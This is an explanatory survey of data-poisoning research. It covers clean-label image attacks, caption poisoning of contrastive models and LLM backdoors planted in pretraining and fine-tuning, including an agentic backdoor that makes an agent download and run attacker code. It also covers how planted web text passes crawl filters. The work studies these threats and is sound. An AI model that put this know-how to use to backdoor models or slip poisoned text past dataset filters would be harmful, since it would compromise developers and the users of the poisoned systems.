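Shafahi and colleagues stopped altering a picture after a fixed number of steps, or earlier if the distance on the right fell below 3, the smallest distance between any two training pictures.

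They ran the experiment 1,099 times, each time with a different test picture as the target and one poisoned picture among 1,801. The attack succeeded every time, and the model was usually more than 99% confident in the wrong answer. Accuracy on other pictures, originally 99.5%, fell by an average of only 0.2 percentage points, but the one added picture rotated the model's decision boundary by an average of 23 degrees.

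Shafahi and colleagues attribute the 100% success rate to the number of weights. With 2,048 weights and 1,801 records, the last layer can fit every record, however odd, so the altered dog picture was certain to be classified as a dog. They warn that 100% is not generally possible. When they added cats as a third class, the records increased to about 2,700 and the weights to 6,144, and the attack still succeeded on all 100 targets they tried. An operator with 50,000 labelled pictures, two classes and the same features would have far more records than weights, and the trained model might misclassify the altered picture.

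The attacker in this experiment knows the exact pretrained network but not the training data. That is plausible, since many operators build on the same few public networks. Still, needing to know the network was a limitation at the time. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (Zhu, 2019) reports that earlier clean-label attacks had worked only with complete knowledge of the victim's model.

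Shafahi and colleagues point out that if the attacker also controls the label, it is much simpler to submit the target itself with the wrong label and rely on the network to fit it.

### When every layer trains

The attack with a single picture failed when Shafahi and colleagues trained the whole network. They used a small network already trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. They altered a picture of a frog until its features matched those of an airplane, then continued training with the altered picture included. Its features moved back among those of the other frogs, the airplane's features stayed among those of the other airplanes, and the boundary between the two classes hardly moved.

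The collision exploited a flaw in how the early layers turn pixels into features. While those layers were fixed, training could fit the frog only by moving the boundary. When training could also change the early layers, it corrected the flaw instead, which separated the frog from the airplane. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) treats this as a general limit of feature collisions, because the collision disappears and the attack fails once the early layers change.

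Shafahi and colleagues succeeded in about 60% of attacks using 50 poisoned pictures, each made from a different original with a faint copy of the target blended in. The network had to separate the target from all 50 at once, and it often failed to. The target's features moved into the wrong class while the decision boundary stayed where it was. However, this network had already been trained before the attack. *MetaPoison* (2020) claims the first successful clean-label attack on deep networks trained from random weights.

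One record can still work on a fully trained network. Peinemann and colleagues showed this in experiments on small networks and proved it for some very wide ones. But their attacker chooses the label, doesn't need the record to look like a picture, and later adds a trigger to the input. They found only a few other papers on backdoors with exactly one poisoned record, so the evidence on deep networks is thin.

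### The argument over benchmarks

*Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* reran feature collision and several other attacks under common conditions, and changed one detail at a time. These are its results for feature collision on CIFAR-10:

| Test | Poisoned pictures | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Whole network retrained, close to an original set-up | 50 | 92% |
| The same, with random crops and flips of the training pictures | 50 | 51% |
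| The same, with the target picture mirrored | 50 | 7% |
| Last layer only, network known to the attacker | 25 of 2,500 | 22% |
| Last layer only, network unknown to the attacker | 25 of 2,500 | 7% |
| Whole network trained from random weights | 500 of 50,000 | 1.3% |

Many operators routinely crop and flip training pictures for reasons unrelated to security, and this step causes the fall from 92% to 51%. The mirrored target matters because a camera never takes exactly the same photograph of a car or a face twice, so an attack tied to one exact image is of little use against a camera. Such an attack is better suited to files that someone will submit unchanged, such as a banned picture that the attacker wants a filter to accept.

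Some of the poisoned pictures also no longer clearly matched their labels. In one example, the original settings made a picture of a cat unrecognisable. The last three tests in the table limited the change in each pixel to 8 levels out of 255.

All of these tests used more than one poisoned record, so they don't directly contradict the 1,099 successes. The closest test retrained only the last layer of a known network, and 25 poisoned pictures succeeded 22% of the time (49% on TinyImageNet, which has more classes). That test used a different network, more training pictures and tighter limits on the alterations, and its pretraining data didn't overlap with the new task. The dogs and fish came from ImageNet, which Inception had already learned from. The perfect score therefore seems to reflect an unusually favourable case, which is roughly what Shafahi and colleagues said.

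A more recent criticism is that the average success rate is misleading. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, tested the gradient matching attack on 100 airplane pictures from CIFAR-10. Training on the attack's poisoned pictures, which made up 1% of the training set, shifts the model's weights in the direction that would make it classify the target as another class. Xu and colleagues tried to get each airplane classified as each of the nine other classes, with eight training runs per attempt. The average success rate was 79%, but 59% of the airplane and class combinations worked every time and 17% worked less than 40% of the time.

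The same attack had scored only 26% in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, with the same share of poisoned pictures. One likely reason is that the attacker in the newer tests knew the design of the victim's network, while the older benchmark also counted attacks on networks whose design the attacker did not know.

To predict which targets are easy, Xu and colleagues trained 100 clean models and checked whether they classified each target correctly after every pass through the data. Targets that the models classified correctly after almost every pass were the hardest to attack. For airplanes, the attack succeeded on 47% of the 50 pictures classified correctly most consistently and 94% of the 50 classified correctly least consistently. A finished model's confidence was not an adequate substitute for these checks. When the attack tried to make models classify airplanes as birds, it succeeded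 on 47% of one group of pictures and 91% of another, although both groups had confidence above 99%.

The measure correlated only weakly (−0.14) with the success of gradient matching for airplanes drawn at random, and it didn't reliably predict success on TinyImageNet.

Xu and colleagues conclude that researchers should report an attack's success on the hardest targets, as a worst case. This measures how powerful the attack is. For a defender, though, the worst case is the easiest target, especially if the attacker can choose among many.

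Their results also suggest that a single record is far from enough for this kind of attack. When they cut the poisoned share from 1% to 0.1%, which is still about 50 pictures, the attack's success rate fell from 96% to 26% on the hardest dog pictures and from 99% to 66% on the easiest. They also computed a lower bound on the share of poisoned data needed to reach one particular set of weights that misclassifies the target. Averaged over the targets in a class, the bound ranged from about 0.04% to 0.34% of the training set, or roughly 20 to 170 pictures. But the bound varied widely between individual targets, and some other set of weights that misclassifies the target might take less poisoned data to reach.

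### Why rare cases are exposed

A theory about unpoisoned data helps explain why some targets are so much easier to attack. Feldman's *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) defines a record's label as memorised if the model predicts that label for the record's input, but a model trained without the record probably wouldn't. Memorisation in this sense is a record's influence on the model's prediction for that same record.

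Feldman argues that accurate models need to memorise some training examples, because real data have a long tail of rare kinds of input. Suppose a training set of 10,000 pictures draws on 1,000 rare kinds, each making up one picture in 10,000. About 370 of those kinds will appear in the set exactly once, and together they will make up about 3.7% of future pictures. A training method that ignored every lone example would have no examples of these kinds to learn from.

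A lone example may also be a mistake or an attack. *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorisation, notes that mislabelled records are statistically indistinguishable during training from useful examples of rare kinds. A network that fits the useful examples will tend to fit the mislabelled ones too, which is why submitting a mislabelled copy of the target can work. For a common kind of input, hundreds of correctly labelled neighbours work against the mislabelled copy.

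Koh and Liang trained a model on the hospital records of about 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would return to hospital within 30 days. They first removed 20 of the 24 young children from the data, leaving four, three of whom had returned. The model misclassified many children in the test set. For one such child, each of the four remaining children's records had 30 to 40 times as much influence on the prediction as the next most influential record. A single false record could therefore have a large effect on predictions for a group this small.

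Poisoning experiments show the same pattern. Shafahi and colleagues, again using 50 poisoned pictures, succeeded on 53% of randomly chosen airplanes and on 70% of the airplanes that the model classified with the least confidence.

Even if the network memorises a poisoned record, the attack may fail. *SoK* points out that many memorised records have no significant effect on any test input. A mislabelled picture may change the model's answer for that picture only. The attack works only if the target is close enough to the poisoned record in the trained network's features that the model's answer for the target changes too.

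*Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), another survey, reports that experiments on images and text support the theory, but that it's unclear how well its theoretical settings describe typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorised examples also help with inputs that combine several rare features. If so, a single poisoned record might affect somewhat more inputs than just its near-copies.

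### The luck of the run

Two models trained on identical data can classify the same picture differently, because training usually starts from random weights and processes the records in random order. This variation is largest for the unusual pictures on which a single training record has the most effect. If one clean model and one poisoned model classify such a picture differently, that is very weak evidence that the poisoned record caused the difference.

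If clean models give the target the attacker's label in 10% of runs and the poisoned record raises this to 20%, an experimenter would need about 200 runs with the record and 200 without it to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a large effect takes far fewer runs. The clean dog-and-fish classifier got about 0.5% of its test pictures wrong, so ordinary errors would account for only five or six of the 1,099 successes.

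Some of the easiest targets in Xu and colleagues' experiments show why the clean rate matters. The attack succeeded 99% of the time on one car picture, but clean models had classified that picture correctly in less than 3% of the checks. Choosing which wrong label it received has some value to an attacker, but clean models would almost always have misclassified it anyway. Clean models classified a second car correctly in 68% of the checks, and the attack succeeded on it 90% of the time. The attack succeeded 22% of the time on a car that clean models nearly always got right.

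An attacker can't choose the starting weights, and the operator may train only once, so a record that works in 40% of runs has a 40% chance of working in that one run.

### Three pictures in three million

The closest thing to a one-record attack at large scale targets networks that learn from pictures and their captions. A model such as CLIP turns pictures and texts into lists of numbers, and training brings each picture's list close to that of its caption. To classify a new picture, the operator compares its list with those of descriptions such as "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest. The training data come from the web with little human review, so whoever publishes a picture can also write its caption.

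Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, paired the target picture with false captions. They chose targets and wrong labels at random and trained 32 models from scratch. With three poisoned pairs among 3 million, the model gave the target the attacker's label 40% of the time, which chance can't explain because there were 1,000 possible labels. Each model went through the data, including the poisoned pairs, 30 times.

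The attack gains something from using three records instead of one. Training can bring a picture's list of numbers closer to a false caption's by changing either list, and the attacker wants the picture's to change. When the same picture has several different captions, changing the picture's list is simpler than changing each caption's. An attack with a single pair lacks this advantage.

Carlini and Terzis's figures suggest that a larger dataset is noticeably harder to poison, although they say it isn't much harder. Attacks with 15 poisoned pairs in a set of 15 million succeeded 20% of the time, compared with 40% for attacks with 3 poisoned pairs in a smaller set.

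A backdoor that gives the attacker's label to any picture with a small patch took far more poisoned pairs than the targeted attack. Carlini and Terzis needed about 300 in the smaller dataset for a success rate of 50%. The targeted attack needed fewer because it only had to make the model memorise one picture, and the attacker could put that picture in the training data.

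## One document in language-model training

The picture-and-caption models of Carlini and Terzis trained on each poisoned pair 30 times. Large language models have far more training data and usually go through most of it only once. In pretraining, the longest stage, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in hundreds of billions of tokens or more, mostly from the web. In post-training, the developer trains it further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. An outsider who publishes a web page has some chance of getting it into the pretraining text, but rarely has access to the post-training data.

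### 250 documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. At each size, they trained models on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common ratio for making good use of a fixed amount of computing, so the largest models saw more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. The team also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice that amount. For each of these eight combinations of size and data, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text and repeated each run with three random seeds.

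Each poisoned document began as ordinary text and turned into gibberish after a trigger. The attack succeeds if the finished model also writes gibberish after the trigger and writes normally without it. An attacker could use this to make a model useless on certain inputs, but it appeals to researchers mainly because they can measure it during pretraining. They can't do that with a backdoor that makes a model obey harmful requests, because a model without post-training tends to continue harmful text anyway.

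Souly and colleagues measured the damage by perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text. They compared what each model wrote for 300 prompts with and without the trigger, and counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 it raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size.

The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens (420,000 out of 260 billion) and 0.0035% of the smallest model's. Although the smallest model's share was about 22 times as large, the attack worked about equally well on both models, and the backdoor appeared after a similar number of poisoned documents.

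"Near-constant" is a fair description, but the experiment measured the minimum only coarsely. It tested no number between 100 and 250, so the minimum could have risen from just over 100 for the smallest model to 250 for the largest with the same successes and failures. Such a rise is less likely because the timing of the backdoor was similar across model sizes.

### Why the count matters more than the share

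A likely reason is that ordinary text never contains the trigger, so training on more of it does little to weaken the response. The same reason explains why clean messages did not influence the unused column in the linear spam filter. Souly and colleagues also note that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset any dilution from the extra text. Their runs with half and double the data help separate the two effects. The amount of clean text varied fourfold while the model size stayed the same, and the attack's success changed little.

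Damage to a model's general quality is different, because there the clean text opposes the poison directly. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much worse language models predicted clean text as the poisoned share $\varepsilon$ of their training data grew. The relative rise in perplexity roughly followed

$$\Delta\approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

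where $C$ and $a$ varied with model size and training time.

In the simplest theory, $a$ is 2. A small share of poison moves the best-fitting weights by a distance proportional to $\varepsilon$. The error on clean text starts at its minimum and, if that minimum is smooth, rises with the square of the distance. Halder and colleagues found exponents that were not whole numbers, and they propose that rare but informative examples in the data explain the difference. Whatever the exponent, the damage depends on the share. One document of average length in Souly and colleagues' largest runs would be about 0.0000006% of the text, so it has practically no chance of making the whole model worse. A single document could at most change something narrow, such as the response to a trigger.

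### Why a constant number is not one

One record was enough for the linear filter, but that result may not carry over to one document in pretraining, even if clean text hardly resists the backdoor. The proof about linear models assumes that training runs until the weights settle, however many updates that takes, while pretraining takes one small step for each batch of text and then goes on to the next.

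A toy model shows the effect. Suppose that each update on a poisoned document closes 1% of the remaining gap between the model's current response to the trigger and the response the attacker wants, and that clean text has no effect on this gap. After $k$ updates, the model has closed a fraction of

$$1-0.99^{k}$$

One update closes 1% of the gap, 69 updates close half of it, and 250 close 92%. The number of updates needed depends on the step size, not the amount of clean text, but it is still far greater than one.

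Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern in fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller dataset. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta, for one pass over datasets of 1,000 to 100,000 records. Each dataset contained poisoned records that taught the model to comply with harmful requests containing a trigger, an equal number of clean records that taught it to refuse such requests without the trigger, and harmless instructions.

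Again the number of poisoned records mattered much more than their share. The results fitted the formula

$$\text{attack success rate}=0.86\,n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

where $n$ is the size of the dataset and $\beta$ the number of poisoned records. Putting numbers into it gives:

| Poisoned records | Success rate, 1,000 records in all | Success rate, 100,000 records in all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.004% |
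| 5 | 3% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 19% | 7% |
| 20 | 61% | 49% |
| 50 | 86% | 85% |

To reach a success rate of 50%, the attacker needs about 17 poisoned records in the small dataset and 20 in the large one, so the requirement is nearly constant. Dataset size matters much more in the first row, where the rate is nearly zero in both columns and a hundredfold increase in size cuts it by a factor of about 50. Under the formula, a single record has an even chance of success only when the dataset contains about two records. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas might fit about as well, so the low end of the table is a rough guide at best.

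They repeated the exercise on GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, this time with a backdoor that made the model answer in German. A success rate above 80% required between 50 and 90 poisoned records, whether the dataset had 1,000 records or 100,000. The size of the training step made more difference than the amount of clean data. When they raised the step-size setting from 1 to 16, the number of records needed for 80% fell from 90 to 20. An attacker doesn't choose that setting, though, and even at 16 the attack needed 20 records rather than one.

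### Several updates in a row

Further experiments help explain what the extra documents do. Souly and colleagues resumed pretraining Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a published copy saved halfway through its original training. The poisoned texts switched from English to German after a trigger. Each batch of 1,024 texts produced one update, based on the average of the texts' gradients. They varied the share of malicious texts in each poisoned batch (10%, 25% or 50%) and how often a poisoned batch appeared (every batch, every second batch or every fifth).

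Success depended mainly on the total number of poisoned texts. How often poisoned batches occurred made little difference, but when each one contained more poisoned texts, the attack needed more of them in total to reach the same success rate. Souly and colleagues suggest that the model needs a certain number of "sequential gradient steps" on poisoned data. Five hundred poisoned texts produce only one such step if they are all in the same batch, and more if they are spread over several.

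The poisoned updates need not be consecutive. In the largest pretraining runs, the 250 documents were on average about a billion tokens apart, so hundreds of clean updates probably came between one and the next. The attack seems to depend on each poisoned update starting from a model that the earlier ones have already changed.

Souly and colleagues leave this hypothesis for further study, and they saw the effect only when batches contained many poisoned texts. If it is right, a document that goes through training once is at a basic disadvantage, because it produces only one update, and strengthening that update can't fully replace the missing ones.

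Some of the Pythia results are further from a one-record attack than they look. Five fully poisoned batches out of 143,000, about 0.0035% of the training data, planted a backdoor that partly survived later clean training, but those batches contained 5,120 poisoned records. The formula fitted to these runs gives a success rate of 14% for $\beta=1$. It matches the experiments only if $\beta$ counts whole batches, so the 14% would apply to 1,024 poisoned records.

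### What one exposure teaches

Each update on a text counts as one exposure, so the number of exposures is roughly the number of copies multiplied by the number of passes. If ten websites republish an article and the developer makes two passes through the data, the text gets 20 exposures, though it counts as ten records. Training software also cuts long documents into pieces, so a very long one may get several updates in a single pass. Some papers instead use "exposure" to mean a score for how strongly a model has memorised phrases planted as a test, as *Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) explains.

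Research on memorisation shows what a single exposure can do, though most of it is not about attacks. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, planted book passages, biographies and test questions in the pretraining text of models with 1 billion or 8 billion parameters. They randomly chose which texts to leave out and which to insert 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, so that the effect of inserting a text could be separated from how easy it was to predict anyway.

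In models trained on 100 billion tokens, inserting a question with its answer once raised accuracy on such questions in three of the tests. So the effect of a single exposure can still be measurable at the end of pretraining.

However, the models mostly did no better on other questions from the same tests. In one test, they did worse on planted questions presented in a new format than on questions that were never in the training data. Reciting text also took more repetition. For Wikipedia passages in the 8-billion-parameter model, four copies made the text detectably more predictable, but word-for-word recall began to improve only at 16. After 16 copies of a biography, the same model could fill in a missing personal detail nearly every time if the prompt supplied most of the rest.

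Wei and colleagues also found that the same number of copies left a weaker memory after training on 500 billion tokens of text than after training on 100 billion. This seems to conflict with Souly and colleagues, who found that extra clean text made little difference. This may be partly because 250 documents teaching one simple rule bring the attack so close to full strength that a little dilution hardly weakens it. Likewise, in the fine-tuning formula, dataset size matters much more for one poisoned record than for 50. Ordinary text may also interfere more with a memory of a biography or a quiz answer, which resembles many other texts, than with the response to a trigger that appears nowhere else. The dilution that Wei and colleagues found is probably the better guide to what happens with a single document.

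Much larger models can learn more from each exposure. In tests reported in *Democratizing AI* (2025), researchers trained existing models further on 200 documents, then checked for exact memorisation. Models with 1 billion to 13 billion parameters memorised less than 1% of the documents even after six passes. Two 70-billion-parameter models memorised 47% and 67% after six passes, and models of that size memorised roughly 5% after only one. The one-pass result is the strongest evidence here that a large model can learn a whole document from a single exposure.

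But the models may have seen the documents before this pass. The documents seem to have been Wikipedia pages, which were already in Llama 3.1's original training data. The largest model tested, with 405 billion parameters, had memorised more than 10% of the comparison documents before the experiment. It then memorised new documents more slowly than the 70-billion-parameter models, so learning speed doesn't always rise with model size.

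Exact recall doesn't prove memorisation either. In *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), researchers collected 1,000 passages that a 1-billion-parameter model could complete word for word, deleted every exact occurrence from the training data and trained a new model. The new model could still complete a significant fraction of them. Many passages such a model completes are licences and other standard wording, which it can piece together from similar texts. To show that a model learned something from one document, researchers therefore have to compare it with a model trained without that document, just as they do for a poisoned picture.

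Memorisation also depends on the text's content and the training method. *Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension* found that sequences with a simpler internal structure were more likely to be memorised after few exposures, while complex ones usually needed many. *Memory Dial* (2026) describes a training method that deliberately strengthens memorisation. At the highest setting reported, the method lowered the model's prediction error even on text that occurred only once in the data, from 3.42 to 2.94. The effect on repeated text was larger.

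### A fact that spreads to other answers

An attacker usually wants a document to change a model's answers to questions that the document doesn't contain, not just to make the model recite it. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, found that a single text can do this by accident. They generated 1,320 short texts with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and added them, one at a time, to the otherwise normal training of other language models. After training on a text that claimed people most often associate joy with the colour vermilion, a model began to name vermilion as a possible colour of polluted water, sand and human skin.

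This effect, called priming, was strongest when the model had given the keyword a low probability before training. Priming usually followed if that probability was less than about 1 in 1,000, and there was very little above that level. It also stayed mostly within the text's subject, so a text about a colour affected answers to questions about colours much more than answers about jobs or countries.

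The main experiments used the text in 20 to 40 consecutive updates, far more than a web page would normally get. In another test, Sun and colleagues included the text only once in every 20 updates, and the link between surprise and priming was already clear after three exposures. This comes close to showing that one document can alter a model's answers.

The planted text was unusually powerful because each batch contained only eight texts. It supplied an eighth of the update, compared with about a thousandth in a Pythia batch. The priming score is a ratio, which also made the effect look large. A keyword whose probability rises from one in a million to one in ten thousand scores 100, although hardly any user would ever see it. Some changes were large enough to appear in the model's answers, as with vermilion, but an attacker would need a particular wrong answer to a particular question, and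 would need it to last.

A single example has much more influence when it is the entire training set, as in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025). Reinforcement learning also rewards good answers that the model produces itself, so it can strengthen abilities the model already has. A poisoned web page, by contrast, gets perhaps one update among hundreds of thousands and has to teach the model something new.

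### What survives later training

The attack works only if the model retains what it learned from the document until it is in use. An attacker can't choose when in pretraining the document appears, and Wei and colleagues show that the timing matters. When they included the planted texts only in the first quarter of pretraining, the finished model had not retained them, even though many had been repeated. When the texts appeared only in the last quarter, the model remembered more than one trained on them throughout. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026), a study of the Pythia models, likewise suggests that repeated exposure helps to prevent forgetting, and a document seen only once doesn't get that repetition.

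Backdoors fade more slowly, at least when they start out strong. Souly and colleagues trained the German backdoor into Pythia until it worked almost every time, then continued pretraining on clean text for at least 1,700 updates. The success rate fell gradually, and in one test the decline was roughly logarithmic, fast at first and slower later. How long the backdoor lasted depended on how they had mixed the poison into the data, but with only three mixtures they couldn't say why.

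The order of the fine-tuning records had an odder effect. On Llama, poisoned records worked best when they were spread evenly through the dataset. When they all came first, a long run of clean records afterwards reduced the success rate to nearly zero. Twenty poisoned records were enough to plant the backdoor at the start of fine-tuning but not at the end, where 100 were enough. Clean fine-tuning seems both to weaken an existing backdoor and to make the model harder to poison. Souly and colleagues had no good explanation.

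Training aimed at the unwanted behaviour removes it much faster. Fine-tuning poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo models on 50 to 100 German questions with English answers greatly weakened the backdoor, and with at least 100 examples its success rate was below 30%. A similar procedure brought the success rate almost to zero in Pythia. The test favoured the defender, who knew that the problem was answering in German, whereas a real developer would have to remove a backdoor without knowing what it does.

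Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested persistence under more realistic conditions. They pretrained models with 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of poisoned text. Three stages of clean post-training then turned the models into agents, which carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. The backdoor made the agent run a command that would download and execute the attacker's code. One trigger was a rare string that the attacker would have to place where the agent reads it. The other was a folder path containing a company's name, which could appear in the user's own request.

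When 0.1% of the pretraining text was poisoned, the path trigger worked on 92.7% of prompts for the largest model, and the rare string worked on 10.5%. A prompt counted as a success if at least one of 32 attempts produced the command. Models trained without poison never produced it. Clean post-training therefore doesn't reliably remove what a model learned from poisoned pretraining text. However, the poison amounted to about half a million documents, so this result doesn't show that a single document would be enough.

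Hu and colleagues also tested the rare string on the largest model with far fewer poisoned documents. With 2,500 documents, the finished agent ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 1.4% of prompts. If every prompt and attempt were equally vulnerable, that would be about one success in 2,300 attempts. With 20 times as many documents, the agent ran the command on only 0.8% of prompts. They trained only one model at each of these lower amounts, so chance probably accounts for much of the difference between the two rates.

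Their 2,500 documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 250 longer documents that worked reliably for Souly and colleagues, so the weak result is hard to attribute to too little poison. A number of documents that is enough for one behaviour can be far too small for another. In the weaker attack, the model had to learn a specific command instead of gibberish, keep it through three further stages of training, and produce it in a kind of task that the poisoned text didn't match exactly.

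It is still unclear whether larger models retain more of the effect of poisoning. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, larger models retained more, and the path trigger's success rate rose from 13.1% in the smallest model to 92.7% in the largest. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. They added short texts favouring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, to the pretraining data of models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and then trained the models on clean instructions. The smallest model kept about 40% of the bias, and the two largest kept less than 15%.

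The two experiments differ in ways that could explain this. A bias between companies affects ordinary questions and answers, which instruction training works on directly. A backdoor stays inactive during clean post-training because the trigger never appears. A very small model may also fail to run the attacker's command because it is bad at writing commands. The evidence that larger models are more vulnerable therefore applies better to backdoors than to false claims. Hu and colleagues expect the leading commercial models to be at least as vulnerable as the ones they tested, but they have tested only far smaller ones.

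Graf and colleagues built each poisoned dataset from many repetitions of only 40 short texts. If those texts were about as long as the comments in the paper's other tests, the largest model's training data would have contained roughly 10,000 insertions at the lowest dose, or about 250 copies of each text. A false claim in one document would have a much weaker effect on the model to begin with, and that effect would then have to survive the same instruction training.

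## How a record gets into training data

In the language-model experiments so far, researchers put the poisoned documents into the training text themselves. An outsider can only publish or submit a record and hope that someone else's pipeline includes it. The chance of this, called the inclusion probability, depends on the pipeline as well as the record, because a page that one developer keeps may fail another's filters.

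Graf and colleagues, who also ran the experiments with Boeing and Airbus, estimated this chance for text that outsiders add to other people's web pages. They multiply three chances, each conditional on the ones before it:

$$P(\text{include})=P(\text{injectable})\times P(\text{captured})\times P(\text{not filtered})$$

A page is injectable if the attacker can add text to it. A crawler, a program that visits and saves web pages, captures the text if it remains after software converts the saved page to plain text. The last factor is the chance that the resulting document passes the developer's filters. The chance of inclusion already accounts for these routine filters, so if it is then multiplied by the chance of surviving cleaning, the second figure should cover only further checks.

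### Public web crawls

Anyone who can put up a web page, or comment on one, can add text to the public web. Most open training sets for language models draw on Common Crawl, a public archive that saves a new sample of the web roughly every month. It supplies all of FineWeb and DCLM, two large open datasets, and 97% of the documents in a third, Dolma 3. Automatic filters decide which pages to keep, without anyone reading each one. Developers pretrain large models much less often than Common Crawl crawls, so many months may pass before any model trains on a new page. However, deleting the original page after it has been archived does not remove the archived copy.

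Graf and colleagues scanned 181,857 pages from a late-2025 crawl and found comment sections on 3.4% of them. To avoid harming real websites, they replaced existing comments with their own text in the archived copies, then ran the copies through Dolma 3's published pipeline. The planted text survived the conversion to plain text 71.9% of the time. Of the documents that contained it, 28.8% passed a set of simple rules about things like length and repetition, 40.4% of those passed the language filter, and 47.1% of the remainder passed a quality filter, which leaves 5.5%. The result is

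$$0.034\times0.719\times0.055\approx0.0013$$

or 0.13%. This is the chance for a page picked at random from the crawl, and most such pages have no comments at all. Someone who posts only where comments are possible faces just the last two factors, which multiply to about 4%.

Both figures are probably too high for a real attacker. Graf and colleagues never posted on a live site, so they couldn't measure how many comments a moderator or spam filter would remove. They also started from pages that Common Crawl had already saved, whereas a real comment gets in only if the crawler visits after the comment appears.

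Attackers can't use adverts to get text into Common Crawl's copy of someone else's page, because Common Crawl saves each page as the server first sends it, before any adverts load. The archived copy contains only empty advert slots.

Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before they train on it, which can remove the part of a record that the attacker needs. In Graf and colleagues' tests, about two thirds of planted claims kept their meaning after rewriting, but rewriting removed the signal from less natural text, such as strings meant to make a model produce gibberish.

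### Planted text in a released dataset

Some website owners who object to AI companies collecting their pages deploy a "tarpit", a program that traps crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages. Others forward crawlers to Poison Fountain, a service that generates normal-looking text and code with deliberate errors. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, searched for the output of such tools in Common Crawl and then in FineWeb.

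They checked eight web addresses that Reddit users had said were serving this material. In the six crawls from January to June 2026, Common Crawl stored 564 distinct documents from three of them and nothing useful from the other five. The failures had ordinary causes. For example, one site blocked AI crawlers, and another displayed its text only after the page had loaded in a browser. Poison Fountain's own feed contributed only 14 documents in the six months.

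FineWeb's source crawls ended in June 2025, so it could have included pages from only one of the three addresses, the maze of a tarpit called Nepenthes. Zhang and colleagues scanned the parts of FineWeb that came from two 2025 crawls, more than 443 million documents. Common Crawl had saved 36 pages of the maze in those crawls, and one was in FineWeb. The page contained statistically generated nonsense, including the phrase "largely outside of the population of Las Vegas", but FineWeb's language filter had rated it as English with 98.5% confidence.

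This is the best direct evidence that planted text can pass through a real pipeline into a dataset that people train on. The rate is very uncertain, because one success in 36 is compatible with a true rate from about 0.1% to 15%. Zhang and colleagues didn't train a model on the material, and the maze's operator wanted to waste crawlers' time rather than teach a model anything in particular.

### How much the filters keep

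To get better estimates, Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the pipelines of FineWeb, DCLM and an older dataset called C4, and ran various kinds of text through them. These are the shares that survived every step:

| Material | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered Common Crawl pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Nepenthes pages that Common Crawl had saved | 3.0% | 6.1% | 5.9% |
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
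| Genuine technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |
| Documents already in FineWeb | 84.8% | 79.6% | 1.2% |

The first row understates the chance that an attacker's English page survives filtering, because only 28.1% of the unfiltered pages were in English and these pipelines discard nearly everything else. Among English pages, the survival rates would be about 31% for FineWeb, 54% for C4 and 0.7% for DCLM, although the DCLM figure is based on only about four surviving pages. All these rates are approximate, since the rebuilt FineWeb pipeline also rejected 15% of documents that were already in FineWeb.

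The differences between columns matter more than any single number. Poison Fountain's text, most of which imitates technical documentation, passed C4's pipeline about half the time and DCLM's almost never. Real documentation passed FineWeb's less often than the imitation did, mainly because of a rule about how many words must contain a letter. When Zhang and colleagues changed one formatting feature of tarpit pages they had built, the share that passed FineWeb's pipeline fell from 91.9% to 16.4%. An outsider who knows which pipeline a developer uses can test a page on it in advance, at least if the pipeline is public, but one who doesn't know can only guess whether the page will pass.

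Code gets through much more easily. Zhang and colleagues found that 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code passed the pipeline of StarCoder2, a dataset and model for programming, compared with 95.0% of ordinary files from the code-sharing site GitHub. Two thirds of the Poison Fountain files they checked by hand contained invented functions, broken logic or similar faults. The pass rates apply only if someone has already uploaded the code to a public repository and the developer collects from it.

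Many developers filter further. *GneissWeb* (2025) lists FineWeb at 15 trillion tokens and its educational subset at 1.3 trillion, or 5.4 trillion with a looser threshold. The stricter subset therefore keeps about 9% of FineWeb's text. If pages were kept at the same rate as tokens, fewer than 1% of unfiltered pages would reach it, though a page written to look educational would presumably have a better chance than average.

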